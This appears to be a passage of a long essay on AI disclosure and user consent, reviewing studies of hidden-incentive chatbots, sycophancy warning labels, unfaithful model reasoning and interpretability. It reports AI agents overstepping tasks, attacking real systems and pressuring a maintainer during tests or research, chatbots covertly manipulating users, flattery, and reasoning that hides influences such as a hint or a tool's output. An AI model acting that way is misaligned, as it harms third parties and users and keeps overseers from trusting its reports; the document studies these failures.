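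The researchers presented the chat to all three groups as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy. Even the people who saw no label therefore had a strong hint about whose interests the chatbot served, and their views still moved 12.6 points. Naming an interested party may do little unless people also learn what it has told the system to do. The experiment can't show whether this is true, because nobody saw the aim in the instructions without also seeing the method and the order to conceal it.

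Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge other limits. They tested one model with one style of persuasion, on issues they chose because earlier participants had been easily persuaded on them. The effect might fade as people get used to such notices. Every participant had to complete two rounds of chat, so the experiment can't show how many people would have refused to talk to the chatbot at all. The accuracy of a notice also depends on the honesty of the organisation that writes it, so they want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

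A smaller shift, like a fall in trust, doesn't show that people were better informed. The chatbot was arguing from evidence, so someone who moved 6 points may have sensibly discounted a biased source, or may have dismissed a sound argument because of who was making it. Policy issues, unlike the factual questions in the Theta experiment, have no agreed answers that researchers could use to tell which happened.

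### Hidden incentives in everyday advice

Campaign chatbots are unusual because their purpose is to persuade. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) studied ordinary requests for advice about careers, money, privacy, health and relationships. Its 1,035 participants, in the United States and Britain, each talked to GPT-4o for at least five exchanges and rated a relevant belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

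Some people got a version of the chatbot with a harmful hidden incentive, such as steering them towards sponsored products or making them emotionally dependent on it. Their beliefs moved about 10 points in the direction of that incentive. With versions that had no hidden incentive, the average movement was 1.4 points. Giving the chatbot a profile of the person's personality and values made no significant difference. Versions with a benevolent hidden aim, such as recommending cheaper products, had almost no effect, perhaps because people already agreed with what those versions promoted.

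Nobody in this study received a warning, so it measures the danger but not whether a warning would reduce it. It may overstate the danger from an ordinary commission, because the researchers also gave the chatbot manipulative tactics to use. But they deliberately avoided high-stakes topics, and a single conversation can't show the effects of months of use.

Several of the same researchers then built and tested a remedy called DISARM, an interface that exposes manipulation during the conversation (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026, *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*). After the third reply, a notice warns the user that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag under any reply that uses a manipulative tactic labels the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Clicking on the reply highlights the manipulative phrase and shows the name of the tactic and the hidden incentive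 it may serve.

In the study, 488 US adults asked for advice from a chatbot that had a harmful hidden incentive. Their beliefs shifted 15.3 points towards the chatbot's goal without DISARM and 3.3 points with it. The software offered participants topics on which they had given low ratings, and unusually low ratings tend to rise when people answer a second time. The chatbot may therefore not have caused all of the shift in either group, but that wouldn't explain the 12-point gap between them.

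A gap that large suggests that timely and specific information about incentives can protect people. It lowered their trust in the chatbot's good intentions by 0.84 standard deviations, but their intention to act on its advice by only 0.52. In about 40% of their messages, people using DISARM continued the conversation without pushing back. Their challenges to what the chatbot said outnumbered their challenges to its motives by about six to one.

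The chatbot in this experiment always had a harmful aim, so every warning was justified. We don't know how DISARM's users would have treated an honest assistant or coped with false alarms.

For now, a warning this specific would also need the cooperation of whoever runs the manipulative system. DISARM could flag tactics because the chatbot wrote down its tactic and incentive before each reply, and the interface read that plan. When Smith and colleagues had a language model identify the tactics from the conversation alone, its labels barely agreed with those of two human annotators, who agreed only moderately with each other.

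### When disclosure makes advice worse

In both experiments on disclosure, the chatbot followed the same instructions whether or not people got a warning. But human advisers may change their advice once they have disclosed a conflict of interest, as *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found in an experiment.

*COI disclosure not a surefire remedy* describes an experiment in which researchers divided 146 students into advisers and estimators and asked them to judge the value of the money in six jars, which held between $10.01 and $27.06. Advisers could handle the jars and study them for as long as they liked. Estimators earned more for accurate guesses, but some advisers had a conflict of interest because they earned more when the estimator guessed too high. In some of these cases, the estimator learned of the conflict.

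Disclosure led advisers to exaggerate more. Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers felt morally entitled to bias their advice once they had given fair warning, and that they also exaggerated to offset the discount they expected. Estimators did not discount the advice enough, so disclosure could leave them worse off than if they had known nothing.

It is less certain that disclosure harms listeners. In 2019, Sunita Sah repeated a later experiment from *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011). Both experiments found little or no evidence that disclosure made listeners' estimates higher or less accurate, or made listeners discount the advice more. The safer conclusion is that telling people about a conflict did little to help them, which is still a serious problem for a policy meant to protect them.

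Disclosure may have worked so much better with chatbots because users didn't have to put a number on the bias. A person who hears that an adviser gains from high guesses still has to decide whether to subtract two dollars or ten. The chatbot users saw what the system was meant to make them believe, and DISARM even pointed to the sentence meant to persuade them, so they could reject a particular argument.

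Software presumably doesn't feel morally entitled to anything, but the people who write its instructions may feel freer to let commissions affect the rankings once users have been told about them. The company also has the same strategic reason to bias the rankings further. Suppose A's seller responds to a disclosure by paying the adviser to switch 80% of its B recommendations to A instead of half. A recommendation of A is then right only 54% of the time, while a user who did the earlier calculation still believes it is right 63% of the time. A disclosure that states the size of the bias and is regularly audited would be harder to exploit in this way.

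Disclosure can also make advice harder to refuse. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people who learned of an adviser's interest trusted the advice less but could feel more pressure to follow it, because they felt obliged to help the adviser. The pressure eased when someone else made the disclosure, and when people could decide in private or change their minds later. People using an assistant at home can usually decide in private and change their minds, so the pressure is probably weaker with software, although a friendly persona might restore some of it.

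*The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah) notes that nearly every policy on conflicts of interest relies on disclosure. Some policies go further and remove the conflict, as when regulators separated auditing from consulting at accounting firms. Aguirre and colleagues put removal first for the same reason: if there is no commission, users can't misjudge its size.

### Conditions for sufficiency

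Knowing about the payment helped the buyer of the monitor because of several things the example took for granted. The same assumptions are what make an incentive-level explanation enough for consent:

- The user already knows how competent the system is.
- She can discount its advice or check it.
- She has an alternative to following it.
- The system reliably does what its makers intend.
- Bias is the main risk.

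In the example, she knew the adviser was 90% accurate. If a loyal version of the adviser were right only 60% of the time, its B recommendations would be right 60% of the time and its A recommendations 53%. A user who had heard about A's seller, and assumed the adviser was otherwise excellent, would trust B far too much. The notice about the commission would be equally true whether the accuracy was 90% or 60%. People can often judge a human salesperson's competence from experience or reputation. They may also be able to judge an assistant they have used for years to compare appliances, but not one that has just started giving advice on mortgages.

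To discount advice, a user needs to know which way it is biased and roughly by how much. Commissions are fairly easy to allow for because the products that pay them can be labelled and the buyer can look up independent tests. Engagement targets are much harder. A lonely user who knows that the company profits when he keeps talking still has no clear way to tell which sentences to discount. He has no products to compare and no independent tests of the answers, and he has to judge the chatbot's influence while it is influencing him. If an assistant orders a monitor as soon as it has chosen one, the buyer has no chance to discount its advice, so knowing about the commission is enough only if the assistant asks her before ordering.

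The case where she had to buy a monitor that night shows why a user needs an alternative. If Moore had known about the research, he could have asked a doctor in Seattle whether he needed to travel to Los Angeles to give blood. ChatGPT's free users can avoid ads by paying for an ad-free plan or accepting fewer messages. But a second opinion is much less useful if it comes from an assistant that takes commission from the same seller, because both assistants will tend to be wrong in the same direction.

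Incentives also predict a system's behaviour only if the system acts on them. Suppose a company means to favour A, but a quirk of training makes its assistant favour B by the same amount. Recommendations of B are now right 63% of the time and those of A 90%. A user who has read the company's sincere notice that it favours A will be suspicious of the more reliable recommendations and trust the less reliable ones. Similarly, OpenAI's statement that ads do not influence answers describes what the company intends, and users also need evidence that the model behaves that way. Outside auditors could supply it, for example by asking the same shopping questions with and without a paying advertiser and comparing the answers.

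Finally, the bias has to matter more than the system's other faults. In the monitor example it does, because the payment raises the number of bad recommendations from 100 to 300 in every 1,000. When our user asks about the painkiller, the fictional notice from the start correctly tells her that no drug company pays for answers about medicines. This may well make her more confident, but about one in twelve of those answers is still wrong or incomplete.

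## Which harms does knowing the incentives fail to warn of?

Nobody gains from the assistant's wrong answers about painkillers, so our user can't anticipate them by knowing whose interests the assistant serves. The same is true of other capability-driven harms. Companies and researchers documented several kinds in 2025 and 2026.

### The makers' intention premise

Predicting a system's behaviour from the company's incentives takes two steps. The first is to infer what the company wants the system to do. If sellers pay commission, the company probably wants the assistant to recommend their monitors. The second is to infer what the assistant will actually do, which depends on the rarely stated premise that the system does what its makers want.

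Most products do more or less what their makers intend. If a shop's tills overcharge every customer, people suspect the shop, because a till does what it was programmed to do. Companies have less control over a language model, because they train it on examples and ratings, then test and adjust it, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Researchers call success at making a model behave as intended "alignment". The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, investigated a model that neither reliably acted as intended nor respected its limits. Its report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026), defines alignment as whether a model does both.

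Some harms arise even when an AI system does what its company wants. An assistant may answer every question quickly and correctly, as intended, but leave its users worse at solving problems without it.

### Mistakes, and habits nobody wanted

Ordinary error is the simplest case. In a study Microsoft published in *Science* in October 2026, its diagnostic system MAI-DxO was wrong on 17% of very hard cases, though it was right far more often than the physicians. Microsoft would much prefer a lower error rate, so a patient could know everything about the company's interests and still have no idea of this risk.

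Errors can do more damage when an AI system takes actions. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. According to the test instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company. It found a real company with the same name, assumed it was the target, downloaded its user data in bulk and deleted records. When researchers replayed parts of the test with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. It seems to have misunderstood the job, though Anthropic also calls it reckless for hardly ever questioning its assumption. Neither Anthropic nor the firm that built the test gained anything from the attack.

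Another incident is harder to attribute to a misunderstanding. Claude Mythos 5 kept attacking real systems while stating that everything around it was simulated, despite considerable evidence that it wasn't. When researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, the model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but behaved much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic describes two faults: a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way justified continuing, and a willingness to risk harm to finish the task.

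Anthropic searched its training for the cause of the first fault and found no single one. The fault did not become more common over the training runs Anthropic examined, so the training probably wasn't rewarding it directly. Extra training aimed at good conduct made the fault rarer, so training evidently affects it, though nobody knows what started it. In a simulated replica of one of these tests, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took such actions about 30% of the time.

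Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had goals beyond the task, so there was no hidden interest for a user to discover. It considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody is asking the model to carry out a cyberattack and the usual safeguards are on. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, but the reasoning is plausible. Still, its tests before release had not revealed faults this severe, and users know much less about the model than Anthropic does.

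### Agents that go beyond the task

In the best-known case of 2026, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending carried out a cyberattack that nobody had asked for. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent tried and failed to get unpublished data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. The agent was internal and lacked the safeguards typical of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or deleted anything.

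Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the incident "completely unacceptable", though he considered its direct effects minor. The incident drew unwanted government attention to OpenAI and brought it no obvious benefit. The agent was, in a sense, doing its assigned task of finding out about medical spending. Someone who had asked whose interests it served would have got a true and reassuring answer, but to learn of the risk she would have needed to ask what it might do when it couldn't find the data.

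A month later, in July 2026, AISI found that models in its security tests had acted against real people who had nothing to do with the tests. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and pressured its maintainer. AISI says no real-world harm resulted.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, or about 21%. Dunton's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (2026) reports such actions in 10 of 122 runs across all the models tested, so nearly all of them came from one model. Neither rate should be applied to an assistant that orders blood pressure monitors, because the models had a hacking task, AISI had deliberately turned on internet access, and Anthropic's usual safeguards against cyberattacks were off.

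In the follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation and also asked the model about it directly. Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5. If a user asks her assistant whether it would ever do anything harmful with her accounts, a sensible answer is therefore weak evidence about how it will behave halfway through a difficult task.

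### A rare event, five hundred times

Damaging actions are presumably much rarer in everyday use. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 2,000 chance of doing something damaging each time it carries out a task. If a user gives it 500 tasks and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one damaging action is

1 − (1 − 1/2,000)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 1 − 0.78 = 0.22

or about 22%. At ten tasks a week, she would reach 500 in less than a year. The sum is the same whether the agent belongs to a charity, to a shop that takes commission or to the user herself, because nothing in it depends on whom the agent serves.

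Her own experience would be a poor guide to the risk. If 1,000 users each set the agent 500 tasks, about 779 would see no damage. They might reasonably feel that they had tested the agent thoroughly, but it would be as dangerous for them as for the other 221.

A 22% chance of damage may still be worth taking. If each task saves her five minutes, the decision rule used earlier for the painkiller makes delegating worthwhile as long as the damage is less bad for her than losing 1,999 times that, or about 167 hours. A duplicate order would be far less serious than that, but an emptied bank account or a cancelled prescription could easily be worse. She therefore needs to know both the probability of damage and the worst thing the agent could do with the access she has given it, and she can't learn either from the incentives.

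Real tasks are unlikely to be independent. Perhaps only the one user in ten who connects an unusual combination of accounts is at risk, with a 1 in 200 chance of damage per task. The average is still 1 in 2,000, but over 500 tasks those users have about a 92% chance of damage and everyone else has none. A user would want to know which group she was in before connecting any accounts.

### Does commercial pressure explain the failures?

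A defender of incentive-level explanation could reply that companies do benefit indirectly from these harms, because the testing that might reveal them takes time and money, and a company that releases its product sooner may win customers. To be 95% confident that an agent causes damage in fewer than 1 in 2,000 tasks, a company would need to run about 6,000 representative test tasks without a single damaging action. For 1 in 20,000, it would need about 60,000. Competitors' release dates are likely to influence when the company stops testing. Anthropic supports a coordinated approach to pacing AI development, which would give safety research more time, partly because models' behaviour is difficult to predict from tests.

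Incentives also affect how soon people hear about a failure. OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August but did not email the agency responsible until 10 September. Companies have little to gain from reporting such failures quickly, though that may not explain this delay. The Australian government now plans to penalise AI companies that refuse independent checks of their models or are slow to report security incidents. Such penalties make sense only if incentives affect how careful companies are.

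The reply is right that a user who knows companies are racing each other should expect less testing than she would like. But nearly every AI company is under that pressure, so knowing about it hardly helps her choose between two assistants or decide which tasks to give the one she has. She can infer that the pressure makes damage more likely, but not how likely the damage is or what kind to expect.

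Removing the commercial motive wouldn't remove the problem either. AISI is a public body with no product to sell, but Dunton reports that it admitted the design of its own tests partly enabled what happened. Anthropic's tests missed the faults in Mythos 5 partly because they had never included a security exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within the permitted limits. A bigger budget would have paid for more tests, but not necessarily that one, because nobody had thought of it.

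### Losing the skill

People who let a system do something for them may get worse at doing it themselves, or never learn how. This harm can come from correct answers, so more testing for errors would not prevent it.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested this in randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, participants worked through twelve fraction problems, and one group had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given it the solutions, so anyone who typed "answer?" could get a correct one immediately. They then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. The AI group solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while people who had worked alone solved 74% and skipped 11%.

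Some of that gap probably came from how the researchers screened participants. They excluded people who couldn't solve at least three of the first twelve problems, but weak participants could pass by copying the AI's answers. In a second, larger experiment, they screened people beforehand, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%. The AI group again skipped more problems, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

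How people used the AI seems to have mattered. In the second experiment, those who mostly asked it for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who had no AI. Participants chose how to use it, so the groups may have differed in other ways, although they had done about equally well on the pretest. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a similar pattern with logic puzzles. People who asked for AI help did worse once it was gone, and they asked more often when it cost them less.

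These experiments lasted minutes, and part of the effect may come from missed practice or annoyance at losing the AI rather than lost ability. The best-known evidence from working life concerns colonoscopy. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 that after several clinics introduced AI to help find adenomas (growths that can turn into cancer), experienced doctors found adenomas in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI, down from 28.4% before. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reviews serious objections to this finding. The study covered only nineteen doctors, the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and the average number of adenomas found per examination did not fall significantly. Long-term loss of skill is therefore a reasonable worry, but the evidence for it is still thin.

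A company that sells subscriptions may gain if its customers can't manage without it, so incentives are relevant to this harm. But the assistant in the fractions experiment was free and accurate, and nobody was using it to sell anything. There is no obvious reason a charity's assistant would have a different effect. A user who knew that nobody profited from her dependence could become just as dependent.

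Loss of skill can also weaken later consent. Knowing the incentives is enough only if the user can check the advice or do without it. A user who has let an assistant keep track of her medicines for two years may no longer know what to check. Even if she was well informed when she first agreed, she may now be in a weaker position to decide whether to continue.

### Sycophancy, with or without a profit

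Sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with and flatter users even when they are wrong, doesn't fit neatly into either class of harm. Companies may profit from it, but it can also arise when nobody profits.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues first measured how common sycophancy is among AI models in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026). They gave 11 leading models thousands of descriptions of things people had done or were thinking of doing. On average, the models endorsed the user's actions 49% more often than humans did. The descriptions included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases.

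Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 participants each discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that either took their side or disapproved of what they had done. Those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Part of the gap may come from the other chatbot's criticism making people doubt themselves. The researchers did not include a neutral chatbot because they found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

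Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9–15% higher in quality and trusted the chatbot more. Some described it as "objective" or "fair" when it was only echoing their own views.

Those preferences are enough to produce sycophancy, even without a commercial motive. Suppose a charity wants only to help people and trains its chatbot on their ratings. If users give higher ratings to answers that take their side, training will make such answers more common. A company that depends on people coming back also has a financial reason not to fix the problem.

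An incentive-level notice could give some warning, though perhaps few people would recognize it. In the fictional notice at the start, the company discloses that it trains the assistant partly on how highly users rate its answers. A very careful reader might work out that this encourages flattery, but most people would probably take it as good news.

### Three warning labels

A company could avoid relying on such inferences by telling users directly that the chatbot flatters people. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested this on 2,610 people. Everyone discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot under instructions to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified. One group saw no label. The others saw one of three banners, which stayed above the chat throughout:

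- The mildest stated that the chatbot was an AI and not human.
- The second added a warning: "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong."
- The third also mentioned that this had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

The table gives the effects of the two stronger labels, compared with no label, in standard deviations. An effect of 0.2 is conventionally small.

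| Outcome | Sycophancy label | Label with harms added |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's integrity | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its competence | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of using it again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Belief that one was in the right | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | +0.06 | −0.01 |

The first three rows are statistically significant and the last two are not. The mildest label had no detectable effect on any of the measures. The stronger labels made people trust the chatbot slightly less, but did not measurably change how right people felt or whether they meant to repair the conflict.

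The contrast is less sharp than the paper's title suggests. The third label reduced people's belief that they were right by an estimated 0.09, and reduced their trust in the chatbot's competence by only slightly more, 0.11. Given the margins of error, the true reduction in how right people felt could be about 0.2, so the labels may have helped a little. But the experiment makes a large protective effect very unlikely.

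An earlier experiment by Cheng and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They gave people identical replies but told some that a human had written them and others that an AI had. Those told it was an AI trusted it less, but the flattery affected them just as much.

These warnings did much less than telling people a campaign chatbot's instructions, which roughly halved its influence. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that this may be because flattery works through feelings. The labels did not reduce people's sense that the chatbot understood and cared about them, whereas Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that people who knew the campaign chatbot's purpose also rated it as colder. Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest that people accept that flattery works on others but doubt that it works on them. They mention, too, that a label may give users a false sense of understanding the system, which could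 make them rely on it more.

There may also be a simpler reason. Someone who distrusts a campaign chatbot can fall back on the opinion she had before the conversation. But a flattering chatbot reinforces the opinion she already had, so she would have to doubt herself to discount its influence.

### Told of an influence and still moved by it

A person can be told of an influence and still be moved by it, which is awkward for consent. People who saw the second label ended up about as sure of themselves as those who had no warning, even though the label was short, clear and visible throughout the conversation, a better disclosure than most patients get. However, the label's "may" was too weak for a chatbot instructed to take the user's side every time, and the researchers didn't test whether people understood it.

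Knowing that wine clouds her judgment doesn't keep a drinker sober. She has consented to the wine, but it would be odd to say that she has also consented to every message she sends while drunk. Similarly, a user who reads a warning that a chatbot will flatter her, and then uses it, has agreed to talk to a chatbot that flatters her. It is harder to argue that she has accepted losing a friend because the flattery led her to refuse to apologise. She probably expected the warning to help her allow for the flattery, so if it won't, she needs to be told that as well.

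A warning like this is probably most useful before the conversation, while she can still decide to ask someone else. The labels did make people slightly less inclined to go back to the chatbot with similar questions. But everyone in the analysis had already talked to it, so we don't know how many would have stayed away if they had seen the label first. Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that companies need to improve the models themselves, for instance by having them ask about a conflict before taking a side.

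### Two risks, four cases

Conflict-driven harm can be likely or unlikely regardless of how likely capability-driven harm is. This gives four possible cases, and a user needs different information in each.

| | Low risk of capability-driven harm | High risk of capability-driven harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Little conflict of interest** | *A recipe helper she pays for.* She must know that it is an AI and what it is for. | *A health service's medicines chatbot, or an agent that takes no commission.* She must know how often it fails at tasks like hers, the worst it could do with the access she gives it, how to check or undo its work, and what long use may do to her own skills. |
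| **Strong conflict of interest** | *A shopping assistant that recommends products for commission but can't buy them.* She must know who pays, which way the advice leans and by how much, and where to find independent advice. | *A free agent that buys from sellers who pay it commission.* She must know everything in the other cells, and whether either risk remains once she has been warned. |

A sycophantic chatbot that gives relationship advice belongs in the bottom right cell if its company profits from keeping people talking, and in the top right if a charity runs it. In both cases, users need the warning that the chatbot tends to take their side and that knowing this may not protect them.

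## Does knowing how the system works inside improve consent?

In experiments so far, explaining how AI works has made only small differences to what users believe and do. Warning people that a chatbot flatters its users did little to protect them, so a company might try explaining how training on users' ratings leads to the flattery, in the hope that people who know the cause will cope with it better.

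### Three kinds of "how it works"

People use "mechanistic explanation" to mean three things: a general account of how language models produce text, a reason for one specific output, or researchers' analysis of what happens inside a model.

The fictional mechanistic notice at the start described the assistant in general terms, as picking one likely piece of text after another. Any company can already offer such a description, and it rarely goes out of date. But it is true of nearly every chatbot, so it can't help our user choose between two assistants or decide which of her questions are risky.

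A simple account of how a model works can also give people the wrong expectations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) examined Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as it completed a rhyming couplet about a man who grabbed a carrot. They found signs of the rhyme "rabbit" inside the model before it had written any of the second line. When they altered those signs to favour "mouse", the ending changed about half the time. Someone who knew only that the model picks one likely piece of text after another probably wouldn't expect it to plan ahead.

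An explanation of a single output might cover why the assistant ranked one blood pressure monitor above another. EU law gives people a right to explanations of some automated decisions. Anyone can also ask a chatbot to explain its answer, but the explanation it gives is hard to check.

The third kind of explanation comes from interpretability research, in which specialists study the numbers inside a model to work out what produces its behaviour. They can now explain some behaviours, but not a whole model.

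### Can a model explain its own answers?

An assistant will readily give reasons for its answer, but they may have little to do with how it reached that answer. For example, when Kim and colleagues prepared their experiment with the fictional assistant Theta, they chose both right and wrong answers themselves and asked ChatGPT why each was correct. ChatGPT wrote a plausible paragraph in both cases.

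When Theta explained its answers, participants rated how well it justified them at about 5.5 out of 7, whether or not the answers were right. Answers without explanations scored below 3. Explanations also made people less curious. When Theta was wrong, 28% of participants wanted to ask a follow-up question after an explanation, compared with 65% after a bare answer. One participant complained that the bare answers "did not explain how Theta arrived at its conclusion". The researchers had picked the conclusions, so the explanations didn't show how Theta arrived at them either.

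Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this reasoning can leave out things that influenced the answer. Researchers test for this by asking a model the same question with and without a misleading hint. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint evidently influenced it, so an accurate account would mention the hint. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a typical failure, in which the answer changes to match the hint while the written reasoning stays nearly the same and never mentions the hint. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Yanda Chen and colleagues that measured how often reasoning models mentioned the hints they had used. The rate was often below 20%.

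Suppose the user says her sister takes the same painkiller without any trouble. The assistant might change its answer because of that remark, but explain the new answer only in terms of doses and kidneys. The user could not tell from this explanation that her remark had changed the answer.

A model's written reasoning still has some value. According to research reviewed in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), it tends to be accurate when the model's performance depends on it, although a model can also keep producing "reasoning" long after it has settled on an answer. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), participants who saw a model's explanations were better at predicting how it would answer a related question, and more confident. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports a similar benefit when another AI model makes the predictions.

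The form of the explanation matters too. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) tested several forms on people solving problems with an AI's help. People who were somewhat familiar with a problem but not confident of solving it did best with arguments for and against the AI's answer, and the worst explanation for them was a summary of the AI's reasoning. People who had no idea how to solve the problem did better with any of the explanations than with the answer alone. Our user with the painkiller question would therefore probably gain more from the best reason to doubt the answer than from a summary of how the assistant claims to have reached it.

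### What researchers can see inside

Interpretability researchers don't have to rely on a model's own account. A language model represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers called activations. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method for translating these into English. One copy of the model learns to describe the activations in words, and another learns to rebuild the numbers from that description alone. If the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals, the description has presumably captured much of what was in them. In the versions Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated, the rebuilt numbers accounted for 60–80% of the variation in the originals.

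The researchers used the method to investigate a case in which a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to do a sum with a code tool. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention that the tool had returned a different number. The translated activations suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool and then relied on that figure. A second method, which traces influences inside the model, supported this. The user got the right answer but would have wrongly believed that the tool had produced it.

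The translations can also be wrong, and quite often include details missing from the text the model was reading. The researchers therefore look for recurring themes and check important findings by other methods. Producing the translations also takes a lot of computation, because describing a single activation takes hundreds of pieces of text. If an assistant showed our user a translation beside each answer, she would have a second AI-written text to check and no way to check it.

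Researchers disagree about how much of a model's inner workings they understand. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* proposes as a working hypothesis that people can now understand most individual neurons, the small units that make up a model, even in very large models. For example, one neuron in an image model seemed to respond arbitrarily to both cats and cars, but according to *Media Monitor* (2026), Cammarata now thinks it was detecting a V shape that they share. The same report quotes an estimate by Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. These views are closer than they sound, because a person could know what every neuron responds to and still not know how billions of them combine to produce an answer about painkillers.

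Two leading research teams have become less ambitious about understanding models completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind's team moved during 2025 from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to more practical problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic. One reason it gives is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who only read what a model writes may miss more of what it does.

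### Adding mechanism to a warning

A general account of how a language model works doesn't require the latest interpretability research, and Zhou and colleagues tested whether giving users such an account makes a warning more useful. They divided 500 US adults into five groups. One group saw only the usual warning that AI can make mistakes. The other four read cards about the risks of using language models for health information. These risks were either general or specific to health, and half of the people in the four groups first read cards explaining what causes the risks. These mechanism cards covered topics such as how models generate text by probability and why their sources are hard to trace.

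The table gives each effect in standard deviations, with its p-value (the probability of a difference at least that large if there were no real effect).

| Comparison | Trust in AI for health information | Confidence in deciding when to rely on it |
|---|---|---|
| Any risk cards, compared with the usual line | −0.45 (p < .001) | −0.14 (p = .227) |
| Health-specific risks, compared with general ones | −0.26 (p = .021) | +0.06 (p = .689) |
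| Mechanism cards added, compared with risk cards alone | −0.21 (p = .071) | −0.06 (p = .773) |

The mechanism cards had no statistically significant effect on trust or confidence in the main tests. The result for trust was borderline, and a second test of the same data gave p = .046, so the cards may well have lowered trust a little. Given the margin of error, the cards are unlikely to have raised confidence by more than 0.14, a very small effect.

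Confidence is an imperfect measure of whether people were informed. Participants were already fairly confident before reading anything, and someone who discovers that she doesn't know when to rely on a chatbot has learned something even if her confidence falls. Zhou and colleagues didn't measure whether anyone relied on AI more appropriately, but participants' comments suggest that they lacked practical advice. Many concluded that they should check important information, though few said what they would check or how.

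The results also varied with what people already knew about AI. Among people who saw only the usual line, those who knew least about language models trusted them most and were most confident about when to rely on them. The risk cards lowered trust more among people who knew little, and raised confidence only among people who knew more. People who dislike effortful thinking became less confident.

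This is weak evidence that people need to understand the mechanism before they can use a warning. The researchers measured knowledge with two questions. One asked how a language model generates text (by predicting the next word), and the other asked whether to check its answers against other sources, so a high score partly reflects good habits. People with high scores may also differ in education or experience. The differences also concern the risk cards as a whole, so they don't show that the mechanism cards helped anyone. If knowing about next-word prediction made warnings useful, one would expect cards that explained it to raise confidence at least slightly.

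Some participants judged the mechanism cards by their own experience. One objected that chatbots "will tell me the source sometimes", which is true but doesn't mean the answer came from that source. Another found that the cards explained results they had already seen. People weigh a general explanation against what they have noticed themselves, and they may not be able to tell which is more reliable.

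### The machine video

Videos might explain the mechanism better than cards. Chen and colleagues made three videos, each under five minutes, that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. The machine video focused on how the models produce text. In the first experiment, 470 people watched one of the videos or none and answered questions about their beliefs. In the second, 604 people also answered eight factual questions with help from Kim and colleagues' Theta.

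The videos had almost no effect on overall reliance. People's answers agreed with Theta's 74–77% of the time in every group, including the one that watched no video. Half of Theta's answers contradicted themselves, for example by describing scuba diving at the sunken city of Port Royal as possible and then as completely banned. Across all groups, people agreed with 62% of the contradictory answers. Those who had watched the machine video agreed with only 57%, although they agreed with the consistent answers slightly more often than average.

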